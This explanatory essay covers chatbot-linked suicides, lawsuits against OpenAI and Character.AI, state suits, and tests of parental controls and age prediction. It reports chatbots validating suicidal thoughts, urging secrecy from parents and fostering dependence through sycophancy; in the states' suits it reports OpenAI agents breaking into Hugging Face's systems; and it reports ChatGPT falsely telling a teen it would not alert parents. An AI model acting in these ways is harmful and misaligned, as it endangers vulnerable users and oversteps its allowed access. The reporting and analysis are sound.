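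Studies that follow the same people over time can help separate these possibilities. In one study of Chinese adolescents that Nagata and colleagues discuss, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence did not predict worse mental health. This supports OpenAI's side of the argument about Adam, but the finding is an average across a group and may not apply to him. The reviewers conclude that the evidence so far "does not point to direct causation" of suicidal thoughts or behavior, and stress that little of it could have detected causation.

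They also report a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. The figures are alarming, but they rest on the teenagers' own descriptions, and the survey could not establish what effect the messages had.

Randomised trials are better at isolating an effect, because chance decides who uses the technology. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistance for either one day or two weeks. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still present two weeks later. The researchers found no significant change in participants'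 emotional state or wider psychological well-being. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so we can learn little from the trial about someone who spends hours a day confiding in it.

A smaller trial, however, found no overall effect on loneliness. It assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games (*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 2026). In trials, specially built therapy chatbots have reduced symptoms in people with mild to moderate problems, but Varadarajan and colleagues point out that these trials tend to exclude people at high risk, the group most relevant to this question.

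Some people at high risk say chatbots help them. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 65 of the 107 participants who rated staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges as very or extremely important said AI helped with this often or almost every time. But 54% of all participants reported at least one kind of harmful reply, such as one that treated harmful behavior as normal or discouraged them from talking to others. The share was 66.7% among people with active suicidal thoughts and 44.1% among those without.

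How often people used AI for support was unrelated to how often they got such replies, so heavier use alone does not explain the difference. The chatbots may have responded worse to people in greater distress, or those people may have raised more dangerous subjects or remembered bad replies more clearly. The researchers say their data can't show whether AI added to anyone's distress.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, in which 30 of them (3%) said, unprompted, that the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have recovered anyway. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1%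 a year earlier. Of those who did, 91.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026).

Surveys like these are seriously biased because they reach only people who are alive to answer. Collections of bad outcomes have the opposite bias. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examines 185 reports from people who came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviews 71 news articles about 36 cases. Both help show what can go wrong in a conversation, but neither can show how often harm occurs, because people who talked to a chatbot and were unaffected had no reason to appear in them.

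### The data that would settle it

OpenAI has the conversations, the risk scores and a record of which model each person used, but it does not routinely learn which users have died. Researchers would have to link its data to death registries under strict privacy rules, much as American researchers already match people in medical studies to a national index of deaths.

A company could compare groups of users fairly by introducing each new safeguard in stages and choosing at random who gets it first. By the usual sample-size formula, reliably detecting a 1% change in suicides would take about 1.7 billion people in each group for a year, more than twice the number of weekly users OpenAI reported in 2025. Detecting a 10% change would take about 17 million in each group, which only a company of OpenAI's size could manage. Suicidal thoughts are much more common than suicides, so a far smaller trial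 could detect a change in them by asking users directly.

Researchers could also use past conversations to compare the chatbot's replies to users who died with its replies to living users who had written similar things about suicide. If it had validated suicidal thoughts or encouraged secrecy much more often with those who died, the plaintiffs' account would be considerably stronger.

Outside researchers have begun to collect such data without the companies. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, analysed 187,093 conversations from 766 people who also filled in a depression questionnaire. Those with more symptoms turned to ChatGPT for support more often, but it did not refer them to professionals more often. The language of the chats was a poor guide to who was depressed. A prediction based on it would rank a person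 above the threshold for moderate symptoms higher than a person below it only 59% of the time. The questionnaire leaves out the standard question about suicidal thoughts.

The parties to the lawsuits also dispute access to the conversations. According to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025), the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son alleges that OpenAI declined to hand over his full chat history. Judge Schulman can order the company to produce logs for the 33 coordinated cases. For a comparison group, the plaintiffs would need the records of users who are not suing, and OpenAI could resist that request on privacy grounds.

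## The claim that children were left unprotected

Governments often limit what children may do before anyone has measured the harm across a population or traced a death to the activity. Child-safety advocates apply the same reasoning to chatbots. They hold that Sewell Setzer, at 14, and Adam Raine, at 16, should never have had their conversations with chatbots, or should not have had them on the same terms as an adult. On this view, even if Character.AI suited adults and worked as its makers intended, the company was wrong to offer it to a 14-year-old.

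The argument has four premises:

1. Minors grow attached to a chatbot more easily than adults do, and are less able to judge what it tells them.
2. A company that admits minors therefore owes them special care.
3. Character Technologies and OpenAI knew that minors were using their chatbots.
4. They gave minors much the same product as adults.

Advocates conclude that giving minors access was itself wrong. This could mean that the companies should not have admitted minors without extra protection, which follows fairly directly. Or it could mean that they should have kept minors out altogether, which also assumes that no protected version would have been safe enough. Common Sense Media takes the stricter position on using chatbots for companionship, which it advises against for anyone under 18.

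### Why minors might be more vulnerable

*Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Microsoft researchers, summarises developmental evidence that children tend to judge information by surface cues, such as how confident it sounds. They are also more sensitive to signs of empathy or authority, which lead people to treat a program as a social partner. A chatbot can sound confident even when it is wrong, and it can express sympathy to anyone.

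A US Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley heard a similar argument on 16 September 2025, at a hearing on harm from AI chatbots. Garcia testified, as did Adam's father, Matthew Raine. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein, of the American Psychological Association, told the senators that adolescents become highly sensitive to social approval at puberty, while their self-control is still developing.

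In an example that Cha and colleagues used in interviews, a 14-year-old asks for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. One chatbot suggested gifts without mentioning the age gap, a reply that would have been fine for a 35-year-old but could harm a child.

Other researchers have posed as teenagers. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites the psychiatrist Andrew Clark, who presented ten chatbots with fictional adolescents in distress. Nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month with no human contact, and four supported dropping out of high school. In a Stanford study, a researcher posing as a teenage girl told a companion chatbot that she was hearing voices and thinking of going into the woods. It replied that the trip sounded like "a fun adventure".

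These tests show that chatbots give teenagers dangerous replies. They don't show whether adults get safer ones, because the researchers posed only as teenagers. The claim that the replies harm minors more than adults therefore depends on psychological evidence. Florida's lawyers also overstate the evidence in places. They cite the month-long study of ChatGPT users by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in a passage about harm to teenagers, although its participants were adults.

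### What teenagers use chatbots for

In a Common Sense Media survey, 72% of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion, but many of them barely use one. The survey counted a few times a month as regular use, and most users spent more time with friends than with a chatbot. The argument depends more on the 33% of users who had discussed something important with a companion instead of a person, and the 24% who had shared personal information such as their real name, location or secrets. Younger teenagers were more inclined than older ones to trust a companion's advice.

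Among preteens, 20% use AI chatbots, as do 9% of eight- and nine-year-olds, according to research by the psychologist Anne Maheux and colleagues that the Florida Attorney General cites. In a Florida Atlantic University survey, 32% of teenage users said a chatbot had asked them for uncomfortable personal information, and 23% had felt manipulated or pressured.

The survey can't show what the 33% of teenagers would have done without a chatbot. Some would have talked to a parent or friend, and others would have told nobody. Advocates usually assume the former and the companies the latter.

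### What the companies knew

OpenAI and Character Technologies can hardly deny that they knew teenagers were using their products. OpenAI's terms allow users from the age of 13, with a parent's permission, and the company has advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Garcia told the Senate that Character Technologies had marketed its app as safe for children aged 12 and over. Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age.

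What the companies knew about children under 13 is in dispute. A federal rule requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, but it applies to a general service like ChatGPT only if the company has "actual knowledge" that a user is a child. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 use ChatGPT in the state, and that widespread reporting of such use gives OpenAI actual knowledge. This is one of the weaker parts of its case, because a company may know that some children use its service without knowing which accounts are theirs. But if the rule required knowledge of each account, a company could avoid its duties by not asking users their age.

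The charge that OpenAI took no special care fits April 2025, when Adam died, better than June 2026. Florida alleged in its June 2026 complaint that the free version of ChatGPT had no age check and that the paid version asked for an age without verifying it. It also alleged that OpenAI gave parents no way to learn what their children were discussing, but in the same complaint it acknowledged the parental controls that OpenAI had introduced in September 2025. Florida still objected that the controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts, and that they alert parents only in limited situations. OpenAI replied that it was adding an age prediction tool, which estimates from a person's behavior whether an account belongs to a minor, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

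### Tobacco, seatbelts and social media

At the hearing, Garcia asked Congress to act as it had on tobacco, cars without seatbelts and unsafe toys. These comparisons support different kinds of laws. Seatbelts protect passengers of every age, and toy standards make toys safe for children. Of the three, only tobacco laws keep minors away from something adults may buy.

Her proposals were similarly mixed. She wanted Congress to forbid "romantic or sensual" output to children and to require age assurance, a reliable way of establishing a user's age, but she also wanted safety testing and crisis protocols for AI products in general. She testified that she had not been allowed to see her son's final messages because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets, and she asked Congress to guarantee parents access to their children's data.

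The tobacco comparison puts the duty on the seller. Nobody asks whether a 14-year-old misused a cigarette, so OpenAI's argument that Adam misused ChatGPT would be irrelevant. But chatbots, unlike cigarettes, can help with homework, and scientists established long ago that cigarettes kill. Chatbot output may also be speech, which cigarettes are not. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It held that minors have First Amendment rights and that California had not proved that the games harmed them. A ban on chatbots for minors would face the same objection unless courts decide that a chatbot's output isn't speech, a question Judge Conway left open in Garcia's case.

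Social media is a closer comparison because teenagers benefit from it and researchers dispute how much harm it does. In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state for $18 billion and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The settlement let teenagers stay on both platforms.

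### The adults who died

In the motion to coordinate the ChatGPT cases, the lawyers described five wrongful-death claims. The Volokh Conspiracy lists the dead as Adam Raine (16), Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joseph Ceccanti (48). A perfectly enforced minimum age of 18 would have kept out only Raine and Lacey. It would not have helped the other three or the three living plaintiffs, who are all adults.

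Lawyers choose which cases to bring, so these numbers don't show how the risk varies with age. But the adult cases weaken the claim that the companies' main failure was not protecting children. The adults' families describe much the same chatbot behavior as the Raines do, including validating despair and drawing the user away from other people. If the same behavior harms people of 16 and 48, the user's youth can't be the whole explanation.

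Advocates reasonably reply that cigarettes kill adults too, and nobody takes that as a reason to sell them to children. Society usually protects children first and lets adults take risks that children may not. If anything, the fact that a chatbot can lead a 48-year-old into a crisis strengthens the case for an age limit.

That reply defends the age limit as a remedy but concedes that the child-protection argument does not explain why the chatbot behaved as it did. Garcia's request for general crisis protocols fits this reading, since these would have covered Shamblin as well as Setzer. A rule that removed all protection on a user's eighteenth birthday would also be arbitrary, because it would have little to do with his actual vulnerability.

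### Privacy, autonomy and access to help

A company that wants to treat minors differently has to find out which users are minors, and that usually means collecting information about everyone. More personalised help also requires personal information. Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, and showed them chatbot replies to messages written in the voices of such people. Some wanted the chatbot to recommend local clinics, but one was troubled by a reply that asked the child where they lived. Another suggested that the chatbot list what is available at each age, so that the child could find the right entry without disclosing anything.

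Parents' access to conversations raises a different privacy problem. Florida complains that parents cannot ask OpenAI what their child has told ChatGPT. That complaint goes much further than Garcia's wish to read her dead son's messages. A teenager who knows that a parent can read everything may stop writing about abuse at home or about being gay. In one of the interviews, a practitioner considered a child who was going hungry because of a parent's addiction. The chatbot had advised the child to talk to a parent, which the practitioner thought could make things worse.

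But secrecy is also one of the dangers the families allege. Arizona claims in its suit that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities about their problems. The practitioners wanted chatbots to lead young people to a trusted adult, who could be a school counsellor, a doctor or a helpline worker if a parent was not safe to tell. This approach deals with both dangers fairly well.

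Autonomy matters more as children get older. California lets minors aged 12 and over consent to some mental health counselling without a parent if the professional thinks they are mature enough. Opponents of a ban can argue that a state that trusts a 15-year-old to see a therapist alone should not forbid the same teenager from writing to a chatbot. But unlike a therapist, a chatbot cannot judge the child's maturity and has no legal duties if the child is in danger.

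The most serious objection to a ban seems to be that it would reduce teenagers' access to help. Teenagers often turn to a chatbot because they can't get an appointment or can't face a person. Companies and testers tend to count a refusal to answer as a safe response, but several of the practitioners thought a refusal could do harm. One said that it would confirm a lonely student's belief that "you can never reach out for any type of support". An outright ban would extend that refusal to every subject. How much harm it would do depends on what excluded teenagers would do instead, and some would probably move to an app with weaker safeguards.

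The interviews are limited evidence because the practitioners saw single messages and replies and could not judge relationships that lasted for months, like those in the lawsuits. Microsoft, which sells chatbots, also employed most of the researchers. The practitioners feared refusals, but most wanted a chatbot to hear a child out briefly and then direct the child to a person, rather than act as a confidant.

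### Laws and inquiries

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test their products and limit harm to minors. The agency can issue such orders without accusing anyone of breaking the law. An inquiry of this kind can lead to a published report or provide evidence for a later case, but it does not itself change what a company may do.

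California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, was the first state law on companion chatbots with specific protections for minors. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts in users of any age. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law's main weakness is that the extra duties don't apply if the operator never finds out the user's age. It is also unclear how far the law covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, since it defines a companion chatbot as one capable of meeting a user's social needs.

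On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which Common Sense Media had sponsored. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other dangers. Newsom objected that the bill might unintentionally amount to a total ban for minors. He had a point, because no developer can guarantee that a language model will never produce a particular kind of sentence. A requirement to reduce the risk to a stated level would have been harder to draft but easier for companies to meet.

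In Congress, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would have banned AI companions for minors and required companies to verify users' ages. Congress has also considered stopping states from making their own AI laws. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose such a moratorium, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The following month, President Trump ordered his officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws but spare those that protect children.

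Regulators abroad have relied on several kinds of law:

- Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had no effective age check.
- The European Union's AI Act has since February 2025 banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm.
- Australia's online safety codes have since March 2026 required companion chatbots to check ages before allowing sexual or self-harm material.
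- China's internet regulator proposed rules in December 2025 that would require a guardian's consent before a minor used an emotional companion, and a human to take over if a user mentioned suicide.

The European ban comes closest to the advocates' argument, since it treats exploiting a child's immaturity as a wrong in itself. It is also the hardest to enforce, because a regulator must show that the system exploited the child's age and that serious harm was likely.

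### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have moved faster than Congress. Attorneys general from 38 states joined a letter to AI companies about harm to children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*. A coalition of state attorneys general was also investigating OpenAI in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

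Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. The complaint's ten counts include unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation and an order barring the collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent. Children are only one subject of the complaint, which also covers mass shootings, bad tax advice and declining critical thinking.

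Florida's complaint even draws on arguments about the long-term dangers of AI. The state says OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on "unaligned AI", which might appear helpful and then betray humanity, but allegedly gave the team only 1 to 2%. In its design-defect claim, Florida lists human extinction among the dangers that it argues outweigh ChatGPT's benefits, because OpenAI and Altman have acknowledged the risk. This is unlikely to help a jury, because the warnings about extinction concern far more powerful systems than the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used.

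In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 3 August the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman about the attack. The 15 states included Florida and six of the eight that would sue in October. Sutton (2026) reported in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that Florida asked a court for the order in late September, citing both harm to minors and AI systems that had escaped their limits.

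On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They allege that the company misled the public, and parents especially, about safety, citing its app's claimed age rating of 12 or 13 and over. They also object to its collection of children's data and allege that it uses sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent. The states cite the Hugging Face attack as well, and Iowa added a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Idaho went furthest, alleging "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

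When she announced the suits, the Iowa attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused technology companies of using Iowa's children as "lab rats", according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It can also argue that the suits are out of date, because they may rest entirely on events before August 2026, when it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. In October, however, Common Sense Media found that some of that version's protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers.

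Such different matters fit into one complaint because of consumer protection law. A deception claim depends on whether OpenAI told people its products were safe when it had reason to know otherwise, and a suicidal teenager, a wrong diagnosis and an escaped agent are all evidence on that question. In Entman's terms, the states have combined several frames through a shared moral judgement, that OpenAI put profit before safety. The problems, causes and remedies remain separate, since an age limit would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face and better containment of agents would not have helped Adam Raine.

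The states allege that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to be agreeable, which suggests that it could shape its models closely, but they also allege that it lost control of its agents. Both can be true, since a company may control only some of a model's behavior. But OpenAI's lawyers will be able to quote the passages about lost control when they deny that the company intended the sycophancy. That would help them against a charge of deliberate manipulation, though much less against one of carelessness.

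Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want the courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values. This remedy comes from alignment research, but researchers have not agreed on how to demonstrate alignment, so a judge who granted the request would have to choose a standard.

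California took a different approach in November, when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens by dismissing "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calling the attack an entirely foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. Judges in the other states could similarly decide whether OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT without deciding whether any of its models was misaligned.

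## Parental controls and age prediction as remedies

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It introduced them on 29 September. Once a teenager accepts a parent's invitation to link accounts, the parent can manage some of the teenager's settings from their own account. The parent can set quiet hours, when ChatGPT will not work, and turn off its memory, voice conversations and image generation. Parents cannot read the conversations. Either side can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

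Linking accounts also turns on alerts. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) describes software that looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, and a small team of trained people who review what it finds. If they see acute distress, they contact the parent by email, text message and phone notification. A month earlier, OpenAI had described human review only for threats to other people, so the alerts filled a gap that mattered in Adam Raine's case. The company later added alerts about eating disorders and about teenagers it had banned over violence.

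At first, OpenAI applied its stricter content filter for teenagers only to linked accounts. It introduced age prediction on 20 January 2026, and on 18 August it combined its protections for minors in a version of the chatbot described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, now gets this version automatically. It is the same chatbot with different instructions, filters and settings.

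On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters from 25 November. Until then it limited these chats to two hours a day, Fortune (2025) reported. Under-18s could still make videos and stories with the characters and reread their old chats. The ban applied to about 10% of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company cited questions from regulators and in news reports about how open-ended chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", but did not say that it shared the concern. But a ban on conversation, rather than on particular content, makes sense mainly as a response to the attachment that Megan Garcia complained of.

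Character.AI was bankrupt by October 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. A new owner could revisit the ban within legal limits.

### How age prediction works

OpenAI has described the signals its system uses and the way to appeal, but not the scoring in between. Systems of this kind usually work in five steps:

1. The software gathers signals. In *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI lists the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use it and how long the account has existed.
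2. A model that has learned from accounts of known age turns the signals into a score, roughly the probability that the user is under 18.
3. The company sets a threshold. Accounts that score above it go into the teen version.
4. The company chooses a default for doubtful cases. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would apply the teen settings when it was unsure. It now says that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users meanwhile get some extra protection, though less than in the teen version.
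5. Adults can appeal. OpenAI sends them to an outside company, Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age.

If 100 of 1,000 users are minors and a classifier is right 90% of the time for each group, it flags 90 of the minors and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 adults. Half of the people in the teen version are therefore adults, even though the classifier is 90% accurate, because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

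Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. If the scores of each group follow bell curves of equal width, the same classifier gives these results:

| Threshold | Minors flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Share of flagged users who are minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 275 | 26% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 19 | 79% |

No setting removes both errors. The right one depends on how bad each error is. If missing a minor does harm *M* and restricting an adult does harm *A*, the company should apply the teen version whenever the probability *p* that the user is a minor satisfies

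$$p > \frac{A}{A + M}$$

Someone who thinks missing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult should flag anyone with more than a 10% chance of being under 18.

The proportions in the example are close to the real ones. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI's system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week. That would put about 12 million minors in the adult version. OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users by September 2026, so each percentage point of adults misclassified as minors would put about nine million adults in the teen version. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media complained in August 2026 that OpenAI had published neither error rate, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

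When age prediction mistakes a minor for an adult, the harm also depends on what the adult version allows. The 12% figure emerged during a dispute over OpenAI's plan for an "Adult Mode" with erotic content. OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and the company postponed it indefinitely.

### Tests of the controls

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media helped OpenAI develop the parental controls and receives funding from the company. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* assessment was still harsh. For it, the organization ran more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026, about half before the teen version launched and half after.

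To test age prediction, the group's staff registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and posed as young teenagers for seven days. They wrote about 1,000 messages about middle-school homework, locker combinations and needing a lift from their parents, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT repeated the age back correctly, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. OpenAI told Ina Fried of Axios that it deliberately relies on several signals and does not simply accept a stated age (*Not safe for kids*, 2026). The test shows that a child who signs up as an adult can spend at least a week in the adult version after saying how old they are. It ended before OpenAI's two weeks were up, so the system may have moved the accounts later.

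In a second trial, testers talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour on more than a dozen new teen accounts, each linked to a parent's account. No parent account received an alert. Over weeks of other testing, the group received four alerts, all on accounts that had already sent a long series of worrying messages. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious message, and the two after the launch arrived within an hour. Common Sense Media concluded that the system reacts more to an accumulated history than to the severity of a single conversation.

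OpenAI objected that accounts must have been linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that much of the testing took place sooner. The group answered that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, but did not say how many. If only a few had, there is little evidence for the theory about accumulated history. OpenAI was also admitting a gap in the alerts. It added the three-hour delay to its help pages only after the test, so parents who had just linked an account had no way of knowing that the alerts were not yet working.

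Other tests gave different results. In November 2025, Common Sense Media waited from 24 to more than 48 hours for alerts, and sometimes none came. AirDroid, a company that sells parental-control software, received alerts within two minutes in June 2026. OpenAI's head of youth and families, Lauren Jonas, said in August that the company aims to notify parents within an hour. The alerts have probably become faster, but parents still can't assume that nothing is wrong when they don't receive one. In one of Common Sense Media's test conversations, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old on a linked account that it would not contact the parents, although alerts were on.

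Teenagers can also avoid the controls. Quiet hours follow the clock on the teenager's device, so changing the device's time zone defeats them. Consumer Reports pointed out that a teenager can open another account with a different email address or use ChatGPT without logging in. The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit that tested the first version of the controls in November 2025, found them "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*. That test predates the teen version, so it does not measure how well that version works.

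Character.AI's ban has had less outside testing but has the same weak point. Before the ban took effect, the company estimated users' ages from the type of character they chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but its announcement raised questions about how the company would verify ages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

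### How many families use them, and what experts want instead

Outsiders don't know how many parents have linked their accounts to their teenagers'. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, listed the number among the facts they wanted from OpenAI. The nearest evidence is a Family Online Safety Institute survey on digital media, in which almost half of parents did not use the parental controls available to them, according to Spark & Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls*. If parents treat ChatGPT the same way, even perfect alerts would miss nearly half of all teenagers. The share is probably larger, because linking also requires the teenager's agreement.

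Parents are only partly responsible for the low use of parental controls. The Cybersafety Research Center tested 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and found that 51 either did not work as described or were hard to use. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that companies deliberately make such tools hard to find. He wants companies to turn on the most protective settings by default, including a time limit that parents can relax. He also wants them to test alerts on a small group first to see whether they help teenagers, which accuracy alone would not show.

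Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to publish what triggers an alert and how long an alert should take to arrive, and to tell parents when the worrying conversation happened. It also wants OpenAI to treat all users as minors until it has verified that they are adults. In the example above, all 1,000 users would start in the teen version and stay there until they proved their age. The number of missed minors would fall almost to zero, but 900 adults would have to show their face or an identity document.

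### What the tools could have done for Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Character.AI's ban would have applied earliest. Setzer was 14 when he downloaded the app in April 2023, so an effective ban would have prevented every conversation his mother complained of, without her having to do anything. But the company would have needed to know his age. If he had claimed to be an adult, it would have had to infer his age from his choice of characters, and a teenager talking to a queen from a television series for adults may look much like an adult fan.

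If the company had missed him, the time and activity reports that Character.AI later offered parents, which Australia's eSafety Commissioner describes, might have shown Garcia how many hours he spent on the app. But she would have had to know the app existed, set up the reports and recognise heavy use as a danger. A ban late in 2023 would also have been risky, because it would have cut off a boy who, according to his mother, was by then dependent on the characters.

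The tools could have taken effect at more points in Adam Raine's case. ChatGPT for Teens might have given him stricter replies from September 2024 if he had stated his age or the system had guessed it from his schoolwork. His parents allege that ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16, but Common Sense Media's test suggests that the chatbot can register a user's age without the account switching to teen settings.

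His parents could have received an alert as early as December 2024, when he allegedly first told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. By then OpenAI's filter was flagging two or three of his messages a week, and the number rose for months. The present system seems to respond best to this kind of accumulated history. Alerts are the strongest of the new measures in his case because one in January or February would have told his parents what ChatGPT, by their account, was urging him to hide from them.

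Parental controls would also have required a good deal of Adam's parents. One of them would have needed a ChatGPT account and a reason to link it to Adam's when he seemed to be using the program for homework. Adam would have had to accept the invitation, keep the link and not open a second account. His parents would then have received a message without the time or content of the conversation, and would have had to work out how to help him. The other controls would have done less. Quiet hours cover one period a day, and he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT.

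Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old whose family sued in October 2026, died when parental controls had been available for nearly seven months and age prediction for three. His father says the family was not worried about him, and parents who are not worried have little reason to link accounts. A trial could show whether OpenAI had identified Mathias as a minor and, if so, what it did differently.

None of these measures would have helped the adults in the coordinated cases. OpenAI offers adults a separate option, Trusted Contact, described in *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. Users can name one person whom the company may notify about a serious risk of suicide, but they have to set this up beforehand, which someone hiding a crisis may not do.

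### Whether the tools shift responsibility to families

Critics argue that controls like these shift responsibility from the company to the family. In their account, a company releases a product that is risky for teenagers and gives parents a tool to reduce the risk, but most parents don't use it or use it badly. When a child is harmed, the company can point to the settings the parents left alone. Stephen Balkam, founder of the Family Online Safety Institute, called OpenAI's measures "a kind of retrofitting". On this view, the company should have made the product safe before teenagers used it.

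OpenAI's default settings partly support the critics' case. The sensitive-content filter is on, and a teenager cannot turn it off. But quiet hours are off and memory is on unless a parent changes them. The families' lawyers blame memory for much of the dependence they allege. A parent has to know that memory might be harmful before turning it off, and OpenAI is in a much better position to know that.

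The reply is that parental controls complement safer design and do not replace it. When OpenAI introduced them, Torney described them as "just one piece of the puzzle". Parents know things that no company does, such as whether a 13-year-old is mature for their age or has been ill. Ambrose (2026) goes further in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and targeted safeguards to age verification and blanket bans, and argues that verification and bans have not worked on social media and could cut children off from useful tools.

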